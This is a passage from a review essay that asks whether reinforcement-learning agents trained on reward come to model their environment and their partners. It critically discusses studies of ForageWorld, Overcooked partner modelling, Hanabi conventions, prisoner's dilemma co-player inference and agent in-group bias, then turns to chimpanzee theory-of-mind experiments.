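The environments so far are small enough for researchers to calculate or approximate the correct beliefs. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much more complicated one, ForageWorld. The agent lives on a 96-by-96 grid but sees only a 9-by-11 window. It has to find food and water, sleep, and escape predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. The reward depends on whether the agent's health, food, water and energy are each above half. Whenever the agent dies, a new arena replaces the old one.

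Trained agents began each episode by walking in widening loops around their starting point, covering most of the arena. They then moved more directly between patches they had already found. This resembles the two-arm problem on a larger scale, because what an agent learns early can help it for thousands of steps. Early in training, the agents had stayed near the start for long periods, and their behavior changed abruptly only after about 20,000 rounds of updates. In a later article of the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they hadn't expected structured exploration, because nothing in the reward encouraged it beyond the need to survive.

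Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time, and shrinking the recurrent network from 512 units to 64 also hurt performance. The agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, eaten less often, and met fewer predators. This suggests they remembered what had happened in individual patches, but recently visited patches are probably also closer, so the agents may partly have preferred shorter walks.

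The claims about planning are more doubtful. A linear decoder applied to the network's memory could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point 50 to 100 steps into the future, better than a baseline based on average movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, but they had also trained these agents to predict their current position, using the true position as a label. When they removed this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance. The agents with decodable positions therefore weren't trained only to pursue goals, and reward alone apparently didn't produce the spatial information that the planning claim relies on.

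The same problem affects one of the findings about uncertainty. In the analysis of patch choices, the agents preferred patches where they had predicted their own position less accurately, which could mean they were trying to reduce their uncertainty. But those predictions come from the added position output, so the finding can't show that reward alone would lead agents to seek out uncertain places. The later article also reports the preference only for some training runs.

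Even in the agents with the extra objective, predicting the future position doesn't require a plan. If an agent usually circles back to its starting point, its current position is enough to predict its future position fairly well. A decoder given only the agent's true current position and recent movements would be a stricter baseline, and interventions like those in Sokoban would be an even stronger test.

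Removing the position objective barely changed how the agents moved, though they performed worse in large arenas. The exploratory loops therefore seem to come from reward and memory, even if the decodable map does not. These agents may have remembered where food was in a form the decoder couldn't read, or relied on simpler habits, such as turning back after a certain distance. Moving the food patches after an agent has explored an arena could help distinguish these possibilities, since an agent that remembers their locations should first return to the old ones.

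## Whether social abilities follow from a model of the environment

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help to explain social cognition, even though its proof involves only one agent. They don't set out the argument in full, but it seems to need four steps:

1. An agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals encodes an accurate model of its environment.
2. The agent can use that model for purposes other than those goals.
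3. The model includes the facts about other agents that social abilities depend on.
4. Being able to predict what other agents do is enough to understand them.

The theorem supports only the first step.

### From a model to an understanding of others

Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't establish the second step. The examiner, not the cook, works out the igniter's reliability from the bets. To use the same information for a new purpose, the cook might have to pose the bets to itself, remember its answers and plan with them, and the theorem doesn't show that it can. Similarly, a physicist could learn a lot about balance by watching a cyclist who may be unable to use that information to design a bicycle.

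The third step fails if the environment contains no other agents. A model of a kitchen with one cook covers the hob, the pots and the cook's position. The cook could be perfect at every goal in this kitchen and still have no information about what a partner would do, because no state of the kitchen includes a partner. Richens and colleagues use a single-agent setting, which lets them leave out social factors but also means the agent has no facts about other minds to learn.

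The cook might be able to use itself as a guide. If it would go to the left shelf for onions, perhaps its partner will too. But it would first have to recognise that the partner is like itself, and then work out what the partner can see and wants. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that an agent that learns by watching others may have to connect its own state with theirs, as a baby connects the pose of its own body with its mother's. The world model wouldn't help much, because it gives the probability of each outcome once someone has chosen an action, but not which action they will choose. The cook's policy does connect goals with actions, so an understanding of the partner would have to come mainly from the policy.

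Now suppose the kitchen does contain a partner, and the cook moves the onions while the partner faces the stove. Where the partner goes next depends on where it last saw the onions, which isn't visible in the kitchen's current layout. To meet the theorem's assumptions, the state would have to include the partner's belief about where the onions are, and the cook would have to see that belief directly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a cook that has to infer what its partner believes.

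Even an accurate model of the partner's movements needn't represent beliefs or desires. Suppose the partner goes to the left shelf 90% of the time after the onions have moved. It may believe that they are still there, or it may just have a habit of checking the left shelf first. A complete enough model would distinguish these cases because it would include what the partner does after the cook points to the onions. But it could do this with a separate entry for every situation, without representing beliefs. The concept of belief is useful because a single fact, that the partner didn't see the onions move, helps to predict where it will go, what it will ask for and how it will react to an empty shelf. An agent with limited memory might benefit from this shortcut, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent uses it. Intent is a further problem because it depends on counterfactuals, and Nayebi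 proves that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine these.

### The partner as a hidden condition

The argument is much stronger if the agent trains with others. Silver and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the agent, including other agents. A partner with traits that the cook can't see and that stay fixed throughout an episode acts as a hidden condition, like the swapped controls in ForkWorld. The separation theorem of Yamin and colleagues should therefore apply to it. They don't discuss partners, so what follows is an inference from their theorem and not a published result.

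Suppose that partners who chop quickly serve slowly, and vice versa. Each partner begins by chopping a practice batch without penalty, which shows the cook how fast the partner chops. Someone then clears the counter, so that the kitchen looks the same with either kind of partner. The cook then gives its partner one job for the rest of the episode. The right job leads to two more soups than the wrong one.

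If the cook's expected total is within 0.4 soups of the best possible with each kind of partner, it gives the wrong job at most $0.4/2 = 20\%$ of the time. By the theorem, the total variation distance between its memory distributions for the two kinds of partner is at least

$$1-0.2-0.2=0.6.$$

If both kinds are equally common, the cook's memory is therefore enough to identify the partner's kind at least 80% of the time. The cook has a partner model in a minimal sense, even though its reward depends only on soup. Unlike the original argument, this one doesn't need a separate step to show that the agent uses the information, because the cook's choice of job depends on it.

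Without the practice batch, the cook would have to guess, like an agent on its first visit to the fork in ForkWorld, and would perform too poorly for the theorem to apply. The cook also has to do well with *each* kind of partner, whereas reward training usually maximises average reward across partners. If only one partner in 20 chops slowly, a cook that treats them all as fast loses just 0.1 soups per episode on average, and it doesn't need to remember anything about its partner.

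For an agent to need to keep partners apart in memory, the best actions for them must also conflict. Yamin and colleagues call two conditions *control-equivalent* if the same actions are close to optimal under both, in every state and for every goal. A chatty partner and a silent one are equivalent if the same job suits both. Even partners who aren't equivalent needn't be kept apart in memory if one action works for both. For example, if washing up suited every partner almost as well as its best job, the cook could give them all the washing up and forget who they were. Mon-Williams and colleagues likewise report, in their paper's title, that partner modelling emerges "only when it matters".

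No theorem can force distinctions that the goals never test, as Nayebi remarks, and this matters especially for beliefs. If the partner always sees everything that happens, its beliefs about the onions always match the facts, so a cook trained in that kitchen never needs to separate what its partner believes from what is true. Suppose instead that the partner sometimes missed a move, and the cook could save time by handing it the onions. The theorem would then require the cook to distinguish histories in which the partner saw the move from those in which it didn't. The cook could do this by remembering whether the partner was facing the stove when the onions moved, without representing the partner as having a false belief.

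Partners who learn are a harder case. Yamin and colleagues assume that the hidden condition stays fixed during an episode and that, given this condition, the visible state is enough to predict what happens. A partner who gradually learns the cook's habits breaks this assumption. Silver and colleagues compare an adaptive agent to a jammed door that opens only on the *n*th attempt. This suggests a partial solution, because the number of attempts so far is a hidden fact that changes in a regular way. Nayebi's memory theorem only compares histories that call for opposite bets, so it allows hidden facts to change. It could cover a partner who learns by a fixed rule, and the cook would then have to remember how much the partner has learned whenever that reverses a clear bet.

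This solution doesn't work if the partner is also in training and changes from one episode to the next. The rule by which it learns or acts may then change, whereas these theorems all assume that the environment's underlying rules stay the same. Silver and colleagues note that environments with such partners may reward bluffing, and that an agent may have to act partly at random to avoid exploitation. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, any predictable sequence loses to an opponent who learns it.

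### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues make a broader claim than Richens and colleagues do. On their hypothesis, every ability that we associate with intelligence can be explained by how it helps an agent to maximise its reward. An agent that can anticipate and influence others can typically get more reward, so they conclude that maximising reward will produce social intelligence in any environment that requires it. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger may have to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts, and a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness may have to persuade young children to make less mess. This explanation relies partly on the presence of other agents, so it avoids the main problem with the single-agent argument.

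This differs from the usual approach in game theory, which defines good social behaviour as an equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average gain is 0.25 per round. An agent that maximises reward therefore has a reason to learn about its particular opponent, which a player content with equilibrium doesn't have.

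The hypothesis combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that the best policy in a social environment uses information about others, which is close to true by definition if the environment "needs" social intelligence. The second is that training will find such a policy, which Silver and colleagues present as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. A cook, for example, might settle for switching jobs whenever the counter is empty, because that rule earns most of the available reward and the gain from learning about individual partners is too small to detect.

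"Reward Is Enough" uses as its main example AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, although it wasn't directly rewarded for either. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce a range of abilities, but weak evidence about social intelligence, because both players can see the whole board and a strong enough player can win without knowing anything about its opponent.

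The hypothesis drew several published replies. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence, only repeated assertions that reward is enough. This criticism is fair for the claim about the best policy, since one can explain a squirrel's bluffing by the nuts it saves and its not bluffing by the effort it saves. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, because researchers can train agents in settings where knowledge of a partner increases reward and check whether they acquire it. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the hypothesis more generally, arguing that maximising reward doesn't explain many of the activities we associate with intelligence, including social intelligence. He calls this kind of explanation "reductio ad lucrum", or reduction to profit.

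Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of the hypothesis but object to using a single number as the reward. They argue that social intelligence is more naturally a problem with several objectives. For example, an agent in a competition must weigh its main goals against the effect of its actions on its opponents' later choices. This example isn't very persuasive, because a reward added up over time already includes those effects. If a greedy move provokes an opponent later, the agent's total falls.

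Their argument about cooperation is better. Agents that work together may have different needs, and a fixed weighting of those needs can rule out a compromise. Suppose a cook can choose one of three ways to run the kitchen, with these benefits:

| Arrangement | Benefit to the cook | Benefit to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does the hard work | 10 | 0 |
| Cook does the hard work | 0 | 10 |
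| They share it | 4 | 4 |

If the cook's benefit has weight $w$ and the partner's has weight $1-w$, the better of the first two arrangements always scores at least 5, while sharing always scores 4. No weighting leads the cook to share, even though only sharing gives both of them anything. A designer could fix this by rewarding the smaller of the two benefits, so the example shows a problem with weighted sums, not with every single-number reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences can't be expressed as a single number at all, such as always putting one objective first and using the second only to break ties.

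Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with a single reward learns about only one trade-off between its objectives. If that trade-off changes, it has to learn again, whereas an agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn good policies for many trade-offs in advance. This affects how flexibly an agent can use its social knowledge. A cook trained to value speed above its partner's comfort may know which job the partner does fastest but not which job tires the partner least. None of this rules out that a single reward could lead an agent to model its partner. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for agents to develop some form of language, although not the full complexity of human language.

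### How social abilities arose in nature

The *social brain hypothesis* holds that primates became so intelligent mainly because their social lives were complicated. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a similar argument in 1976, and Richens and colleagues cite a 1998 version by Robin Dunbar. They also cite Hills and colleagues (2015) for the idea that uncertain resources were the main cause. Richens and colleagues suggest that neither pressure may be necessary, because the risk of death alone could have forced animals to learn world models.

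This explanation seems incomplete, because almost every animal faces deadly risks and few show signs of a theory of mind. The theorem also assumes an agent that is already competent at a wide range of goals. An evolutionary explanation has to include why an animal needed such a range when many others get by with a few reliable habits. Possible reasons include living in a complicated group and having to find scattered, unpredictable food. The theorem would then explain what competent animals have to learn, but the older theories would still be needed to explain why they had to become so competent.

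In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien describes the evidence that first convinced her of the social brain hypothesis. Primate species that live in larger groups tend to have a higher neocortex ratio, which is the size of the brain's outer layer relative to the rest of the brain. But when she and her colleagues tested the hypothesis themselves, they reached a different conclusion.

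In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used a much larger sample of primates than earlier work, more recent family trees and updated statistical methods. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, which can itself make species' brains similar, they found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones. Earlier studies had also disagreed about the effects of different social and mating systems, which is a further reason to doubt that social life explains brain size on its own.

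This counts against social life as the main cause of large brains, but it is only indirect evidence about social abilities, because two species with brains of the same size may use them differently. It is also unclear why fruit matters. Finding it may take more memory and planning, which would support the theory about uncertain resources, or a richer diet may provide enough energy to run a larger brain. The best test of the suggestion of Richens and colleagues would include animals that evolved with no social life, but the study only compares primates with more and less complicated social lives.

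In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien says that complex foraging, social structures and cognitive abilities probably evolved together. An account of the study on TheScienceBreaker suggests that selection in humans may first have favoured technological intelligence, because hunting and cooking require demanding technology. The resulting changes in the brain may then have provided a basis for complex social skills.

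That is probably the version of evolutionary history most favourable to Richens and colleagues, because in it abilities that developed for practical tasks later served social ones. But social life is still essential in this version, because someone who had learned to predict fire and animals would have a head start in predicting people but would still have to learn from other people what they tend to want, notice and believe.

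## How agents come to track their partners' traits

By the argument of the previous section, a cook that has to choose its partner's job and does well with every kind of partner must remember something about its current partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained such cooks in five Overcooked-AI layouts, none larger than five squares by five, and examined what the cooks remembered. Each partner combined two ready-made networks, one that put ingredients in the pot and one that served the soup. For each job, the partner had to pause for a fixed number of steps between actions. The researchers drew the two pauses at random for each episode from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps, which gave 36 possible partners. The cook itself always paused for two steps, and it could switch its partner from one job to the other at any time.

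The cook earned reward for every soup delivered. For the first 5 million steps of training, it also earned a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and for cooking the soup once the ingredients were right. The bonus was unrelated to what the cook knew about its partner, so the cook still counts as goal-trained.

Across the five kitchens, this cook earned more than a cook with no memory and more than a recurrent cook trained with a single partner. It also matched partners to jobs better. The faster a partner was with ingredients compared with serving, the more time that partner spent on ingredients. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the 24 test partners as new to the cook, but they drew the test pauses from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Because 2 and 3 also occurred in training, only 21 of the 25 possible combinations were new. A partner with a pause of 8 is also much like one with a pause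 of 7 or 9. So the cook probably hadn't memorised a routine for each partner, but it only had to generalise to partners quite similar to those it had trained with.

### Reading a partner's speed from the cook's memory

For the probe analysis, Mon-Williams and colleagues paired each trained cook with 46 partners in every kitchen, for 20 episodes per partner. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the cook's memory, averaged over the episode up to a given step. At the first step, before the cook had seen anything of its partner, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on.

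The researchers compared three recurrent cooks. Accuracy was highest for the cook that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. It was much lower for a cook that had trained with equally varied partners but had no control over what they did. That cook's memory held even less information about its partners than the memory of the third cook, which had worked with only one partner. The study's main finding is that meeting many partners did not by itself lead the cook to keep track of them.

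The probes' task was easier than it may seem from the number of partners. The test pauses allow only 25 combinations, so at least 21 of the 46 partners must have come from elsewhere, presumably the training set. The researchers also trained the probe on 16 episodes with each partner and tested it on the other four, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar partner and may simply have memorised each one's speeds.

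### The partner or the kitchen?

When the partner is slow with ingredients, the pot fills late and the cook waits longer. Any memory of the last hundred steps will contain traces of these delays, whether or not the cook uses them to judge its partner. The cook trained with one partner never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet probes could read their speeds from its memory with growing accuracy. Much of what the probes found in the best cook may therefore be a record of events in the kitchen, and only the gap between the two cooks is evidence for the effect of training with many partners. A comparison with random numbers can't separate that effect from the record of events, because random numbers contain no trace of the kitchen. Probes on an untrained network and on the current observation would have been more useful.

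The probes may also have detected the cook's own decision about which job to give its partner. A cook that can't assign jobs makes no such decision, so the probe results for the two cooks could differ partly for this reason, even if both had learned equally much about their partners. Comparing episodes in which the cook assigned the same job to partners of different speeds would help to settle this.

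The study doesn't include a causal intervention, which would be better evidence still. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting the memory from the end of one episode into the start of another, to see whether it helps the cook with the same partner. Transplanting a memory formed with a different partner would be even more informative. If that partner was fast at the pot and the new one is slow there, the cook should start by giving the new partner the wrong job.

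The closest they came was to change the partner partway through. They trained another cook in 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at an unpredictable moment. In the tests, they swapped a partner who was faster with ingredients for one who was faster at serving at step 300. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the change, and the cook moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. Its memory also came to resemble the memory it formed when it had the second kind of partner from the start. So the cook doesn't simply stick with its first impression. But a simple rule of switching jobs whenever the counter stays empty would also produce a recovery.

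In a third experiment, the cook could not see its partner. It received only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. The partners now did one job, putting onions in the pot, and differed in how often they acted at random. The cook could presumably learn about them from whether it got soup from the pot. With six new partners in each of the five kitchens, it averaged 9.43 soups per episode. A blind cook trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and a blind cook without memory averaged 1.08.

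Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that blind cooks model their partners too, but they report only the number of soups, not a probe of the cook's memory. The lowest score is weak evidence about partner modelling, since a blind cook without memory doesn't know what it has already put in the pot. The comparison with 5.8 is fairer, but training with erratic partners may just have taught the cook to fetch onions whenever it finds no soup, which works with good and bad partners alike. Each of the six test partners acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the cook can recognise a mediocre partner.

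All these results come from one game. For the experiments with visible partners, the researchers trained each type of cook five times per kitchen and kept the version with the highest reward, so these results show what reward training can produce but not how often it does. The trait, a partner's speed, is also a very simple fact about behaviour, and a cook can track it without attributing beliefs or aims to the partner.

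### What knowing a partner is worth

Why should control over the partner's job matter so much? Let $S(\pi,z)$ be the average number of soups that a rule $\pi$ produces with a partner of kind $z$, counting only rules that use no memory of the partner. The most that a cook can gain by tracking its partner is

$$V=\sum_z P(z)\,\max_\pi S(\pi,z)\;-\;\max_\pi\sum_z P(z)\,S(\pi,z).$$

The first part is the average for a cook that knows its partner's kind from the start and picks the best rule for that kind. The second part is the average for the best single rule. If two kinds of partner are equally common, and the right job yields 10 soups and the wrong one 8, then $V = 10-9 = 1$. With only one kind of partner, $V$ is zero. A good rule that reacts to the counter or the pot also reduces $V$, because it raises the second part.

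When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the cook faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner, apparently because $V$ was too small. For example, a very quick cook might make 14 soups with its partner in the right job and 13.8 with its partner in the wrong one, so that $V$ is only 0.1. A slower cook had trouble learning to make soup at all. The two-step pause was a compromise between these problems, so partner modelling emerged in a setting tuned to reward it.

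A cook that can't assign jobs may still benefit from knowing its partner, since it can fetch more onions itself when its partner is slow. But $V$ is probably smaller for this cook. That would explain why its memory held less than that of the cook in control, but not why it held less than that of the cook with a single partner. Filtering may explain the second gap. Lambrechts and colleagues observed that training gradually removed irrelevant information from an agent's memory. A cook that has met many partners whose differences hardly matter may have learned to filter those differences out, which a cook with a single partner had no chance to learn.

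If that is right, more variety among partners won't necessarily help. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes some ways to create variety, such as saving copies of agents from the start, middle and end of training, or randomly changing the reward for each partner so that it develops its own preferences. In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues compare five such populations of partners in six Overcooked kitchens. They trained a recurrent agent with each population and then paired it with partners from outside that population. They also replaced the agent's partner halfway through an episode with another from its training population, and measured how much the reward fell. An agent that had adjusted to its first partner should do worse after the swap.

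| How the partners came to differ | Variety in the jobs they did | Loss after a swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved at different stages of training | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Bonus for varied courses of play | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Random rewards for separate jobs | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Systematic search for variety | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

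The most varied population produced the worst agent. Its performance did not drop when its partner changed, so it had probably learned to treat all partners alike. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population helps if it leads the agent to model its partners, and they report a rank correlation of 0.7 between the drop in performance after a swap and the score with new partners. With only five populations this is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five items agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The measure can also mislead, because an agent that models its partner well and notices the change quickly, like the cook that recovered after step 300, would lose very little and look as if it had no model.

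### When a cheap cue gets in the way

An agent may fail to track its partners' traits even when tracking them would help it. Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a rowing game for *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*. Eight times per episode, six players pair up to row boats across a river. Some players always paddle and others flail, and a boat crosses quickly if both rowers paddle. Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it for the whole episode. During training, colour was correlated with rowing style.

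In the first race, colour is the best cue an agent has for whether a partner will paddle. By the last, it should have seen enough to seek out known paddlers. If 80% of purple players and 20% of teal players paddle, choosing purple gives the agent a paddler 80% of the time. Remembering individuals can raise this by at most 20 percentage points, and only if the agent connects a four-pixel badge with how that player rowed a race or more ago.

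After a billion steps of training, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues placed the agents among players whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed. The agents continued to choose partners by colour, which reduced their own reward. Agents with memory did slightly better than those without but were still highly biased. Even with diverse partners, a memory and a reward that depended on choosing well, agents failed to learn most of what would have been useful to know about individuals. Putting a crown on players who had mostly paddled in the last race reduced the bias, and the longer the crown stayed visible, the less biased the choices were. In the strongest version, the crown lasted until the next choice of partner, so the agent had almost nothing to remember.

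### Private conventions

Agents often train by *self-play*, with copies of themselves as partners. This removes most of the reason to learn about partners. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players work together to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from the others. A hint must be true and point out every card it applies to, so it rarely identifies a card completely. Good play therefore relies on conventions about what hints imply, as Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*.

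In self-play, a hint can mean anything. Two copies of an agent might settle on a code in which any hint about red means "play your oldest card". Both use the same code because they are the same network, so neither has to work out what the other's hints mean. In the terms used above, $V$ is zero in self-play because there is only one kind of partner, even if the agent plays very well. If there were ten equally good codes and each agent learned one at random, two agents from separate training runs would share a code only 10% of the time.

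Fuchs and colleagues tried to build a theory of mind into a self-play agent. They gave it calculated probabilities for its own cards and an estimate of what each teammate believed about their own. Adding the estimates of teammates' beliefs did not alone raise scores above a standard agent's. Scores rose when the researchers also rewarded hints that brought a teammate's estimated beliefs closer to the truth, and in five-player games the gain was two points out of a possible 25. This second agent was not goal-trained, because part of its reward depended on what its teammates believed. Agents that share a code may have little need for estimates of each other's beliefs, though the first result doesn't prove that such estimates are useless.

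Changing the environment does not necessarily prevent private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if they reach the same one of two goals and stay there (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). They moved the goals around during self-play. The agents coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. Agents given the same kind of training in Overcooked also differed from one another in their habits. When holding an onion just below a pot, some preferred to move left, while others preferred to move up or use the pot.

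Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with a whole population of such partners across many kitchen layouts. It did better than the alternatives with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens, and it scored highest when 73 people each played with every type of agent. Researchers could also infer a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. However, the agent was also trained to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. Without this prediction objective, it coordinated less well. Earlier researchers had trained standard models with both varied partners and varied kitchens, and those agents performed poorly. Like the results of Oguntola and colleagues' belief bonus, this suggests that agents trained on reward alone don't learn some useful things about their partners, at least when the kitchen changes as well.

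### Working out an opponent's strategy

Partners are harder to deal with when their goals partly conflict with the agent's own, as in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each of two players can cooperate or defect. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, the best strategy depends on the opponent. It is best to defect every time against someone who always cooperates, but to cooperate with someone who copies your last move.

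Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on games of 100 rounds. The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player defined by five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round, and its chance after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew the fixed players at random from all possible ones and never told the agents whom they were facing.

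This resembles the slot machine whose arms have unknown payoffs. If an opponent has cooperated after 8 of 10 rounds of mutual cooperation, the best estimate of its chance of doing so again is $(8+1)/(10+2)=0.75$. To get that evidence, the agent has to cooperate for a while. Agents trained against the fixed players learned to do something similar, and within a single game they moved towards the best response to whichever player they faced.

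The agents also learned to cooperate with each other, which reward training often fails to achieve in this game. Weis and colleagues attribute this to *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. An agent that adapts to its opponent is vulnerable to extortion, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both ended up doing so.

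Two further experiments support this account. The agents ended up defecting if they trained only against other learning agents, and also if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing, including a fixed player's five probabilities. In the second case, agents that already know their opponent have no need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't influence them by how it plays.

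This is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to infer how its opponent plays, although Weis and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and not their memories. Their detailed analysis of the stages relies mainly on agents that also learned to predict the moves, observations and rewards in their games, so these agents don't count as goal-trained. But agents trained by a standard method on reward alone passed through similar stages and also ended up cooperating. The agents still infer only a pattern of responses, because five numbers completely describe a fixed player and it has no hidden goals to discover.

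### Favouring one's own colour

By the final rounds of these games, each agent had learned that cooperation was the best reply to pressure, but an observer who saw only those rounds might suppose that the agents trusted each other. Behaviour that looks like loyalty to a group can also have a non-social cause. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), eight red and eight blue agents learned a game from scratch. They collected coloured resources and then chose others to interact with, and both agents in an interaction earned more if they had collected similar resources. An agent's own colour did not affect anyone's reward. However, the agents played some of their games only with others of their own colour, so they usually had more experience with that colour.

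Köster and colleagues regularly tested frozen copies of the agents by letting them choose between two motionless agents, one red and one blue. The copies preferred their own colour. People show similar preferences even when experimenters assign them to groups arbitrarily, and psychologists have explained this by evolved instincts for forming alliances or by a desire for self-esteem. The agents had neither, but they had learned that approaching a familiar-looking agent leads to reward, and had learned this more slowly for agents that looked different.

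The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents' experience. The bias was strongest in agents that never met the other colour, and it faded over time in those that did. Making the two colours more alike reduced it. The bias stayed very high when a wall let agents see the other group but not interact with it, and it disappeared when the game's layout made agents mostly meet the other colour. Loyalty to their own group would not obviously explain why the agents' bias depended so closely on opportunities to earn reward with the other group.

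These agents also trained on an objective that involved predicting their own later observations, so they weren't trained only to pursue goals. That objective didn't single out groups, but it may have affected how easily the agents learned to recognise each other.

Other agents' choices can also bias whom an agent interacts with. Köster and colleagues placed an agent with equal experience of both colours among biased agents, and it too interacted more with its own colour, because the others were also choosing whom to interact with. Someone looking only at the record of who met whom would wrongly conclude that this agent was biased. The test with two motionless agents avoids this mistake because only the agent under test can act.

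In a final experiment, one agent in each group was a bad partner, meaning that after an interaction with it, both agents stayed frozen for longer than usual. A single pixel distinguished each agent from the rest of its group. Agents didn't learn to avoid either group's bad partner when the delay was short, and they learned to avoid both when it was very long. At intermediate delays, they were better at avoiding their own group's bad partner than the other group's. Training runs where this difference was larger also tended to show a stronger overall bias, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 in two versions of the experiment (13 runs each). The agents therefore learned about individual partners only when they had enough experience with them and mistakes were serious enough, and they treated the rest as interchangeable members of a group.

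## Whether reward-trained agents represent what others see and believe

A cook can learn that its partner chops slowly without considering what the partner sees or believes. Another agent's view and beliefs matter more when both are after the same food. Suppose a weak animal could take food from behind a screen, but a stronger rival will punish it if they meet there. The weak animal might react only to where the rival is standing, or it might also track what the rival can see now, what it knows from having seen it earlier, or what it still believes after the facts have changed.

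To tell these apart, imagine that the food is behind screen B, out of the rival's sight. An *informed* rival watched the food go there, and an *uninformed* rival saw nothing. A *misinformed* rival saw the food go behind screen A but missed its move to B. An animal that tracks only its rival's position or current view has no reason to treat these rivals differently. One that tracks knowledge should be most cautious with the informed rival. Only an animal that tracks false beliefs should expect the misinformed rival to go to A. It should therefore treat that rival as less of a threat than an uninformed one, which might go to either screen.

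Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mind the Gap* that children learn that people can be ignorant of a fact before they learn that people can be wrong about it. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe.

### Competing with a dominant chimpanzee

The machine tests are modelled on an experiment by Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant took almost everything it could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant only, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the piece both could see. The subordinates might just have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant approached, so the researchers gave the subordinate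 a small head start and made it choose first. On some trials they also closed the dominant's door so that the subordinate couldn't watch it.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether chimpanzees track what others know, not just what they can see. A subordinate watched an experimenter hide food on its side of one of two barriers, while a dominant was informed, uninformed or misinformed about the food's location. When the subordinate chose, it always saw the same scene, with food behind one barrier and a closed door across the room. Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed than when it had watched the hiding, and the ninth showed no difference. The split was the same when misinformed dominants were compared with informed ones. Performance didn't change over four sessions, so the animals probably weren't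 learning a trick during the experiment. Subordinates also did better when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched the hiding with one that hadn't.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of who has seen what. It isn't evidence about false belief, because the researchers compared misinformed dominants with informed ones, and a subordinate could pass by tracking only whether the dominant knew where the food was. In a third experiment, subordinates chose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen in its current place, and they showed no reliable preference. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the change in the type of competition, and they may be right, but the choice should have been easy for an animal that tracks what its rival knows.

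### The same contest in a gridworld

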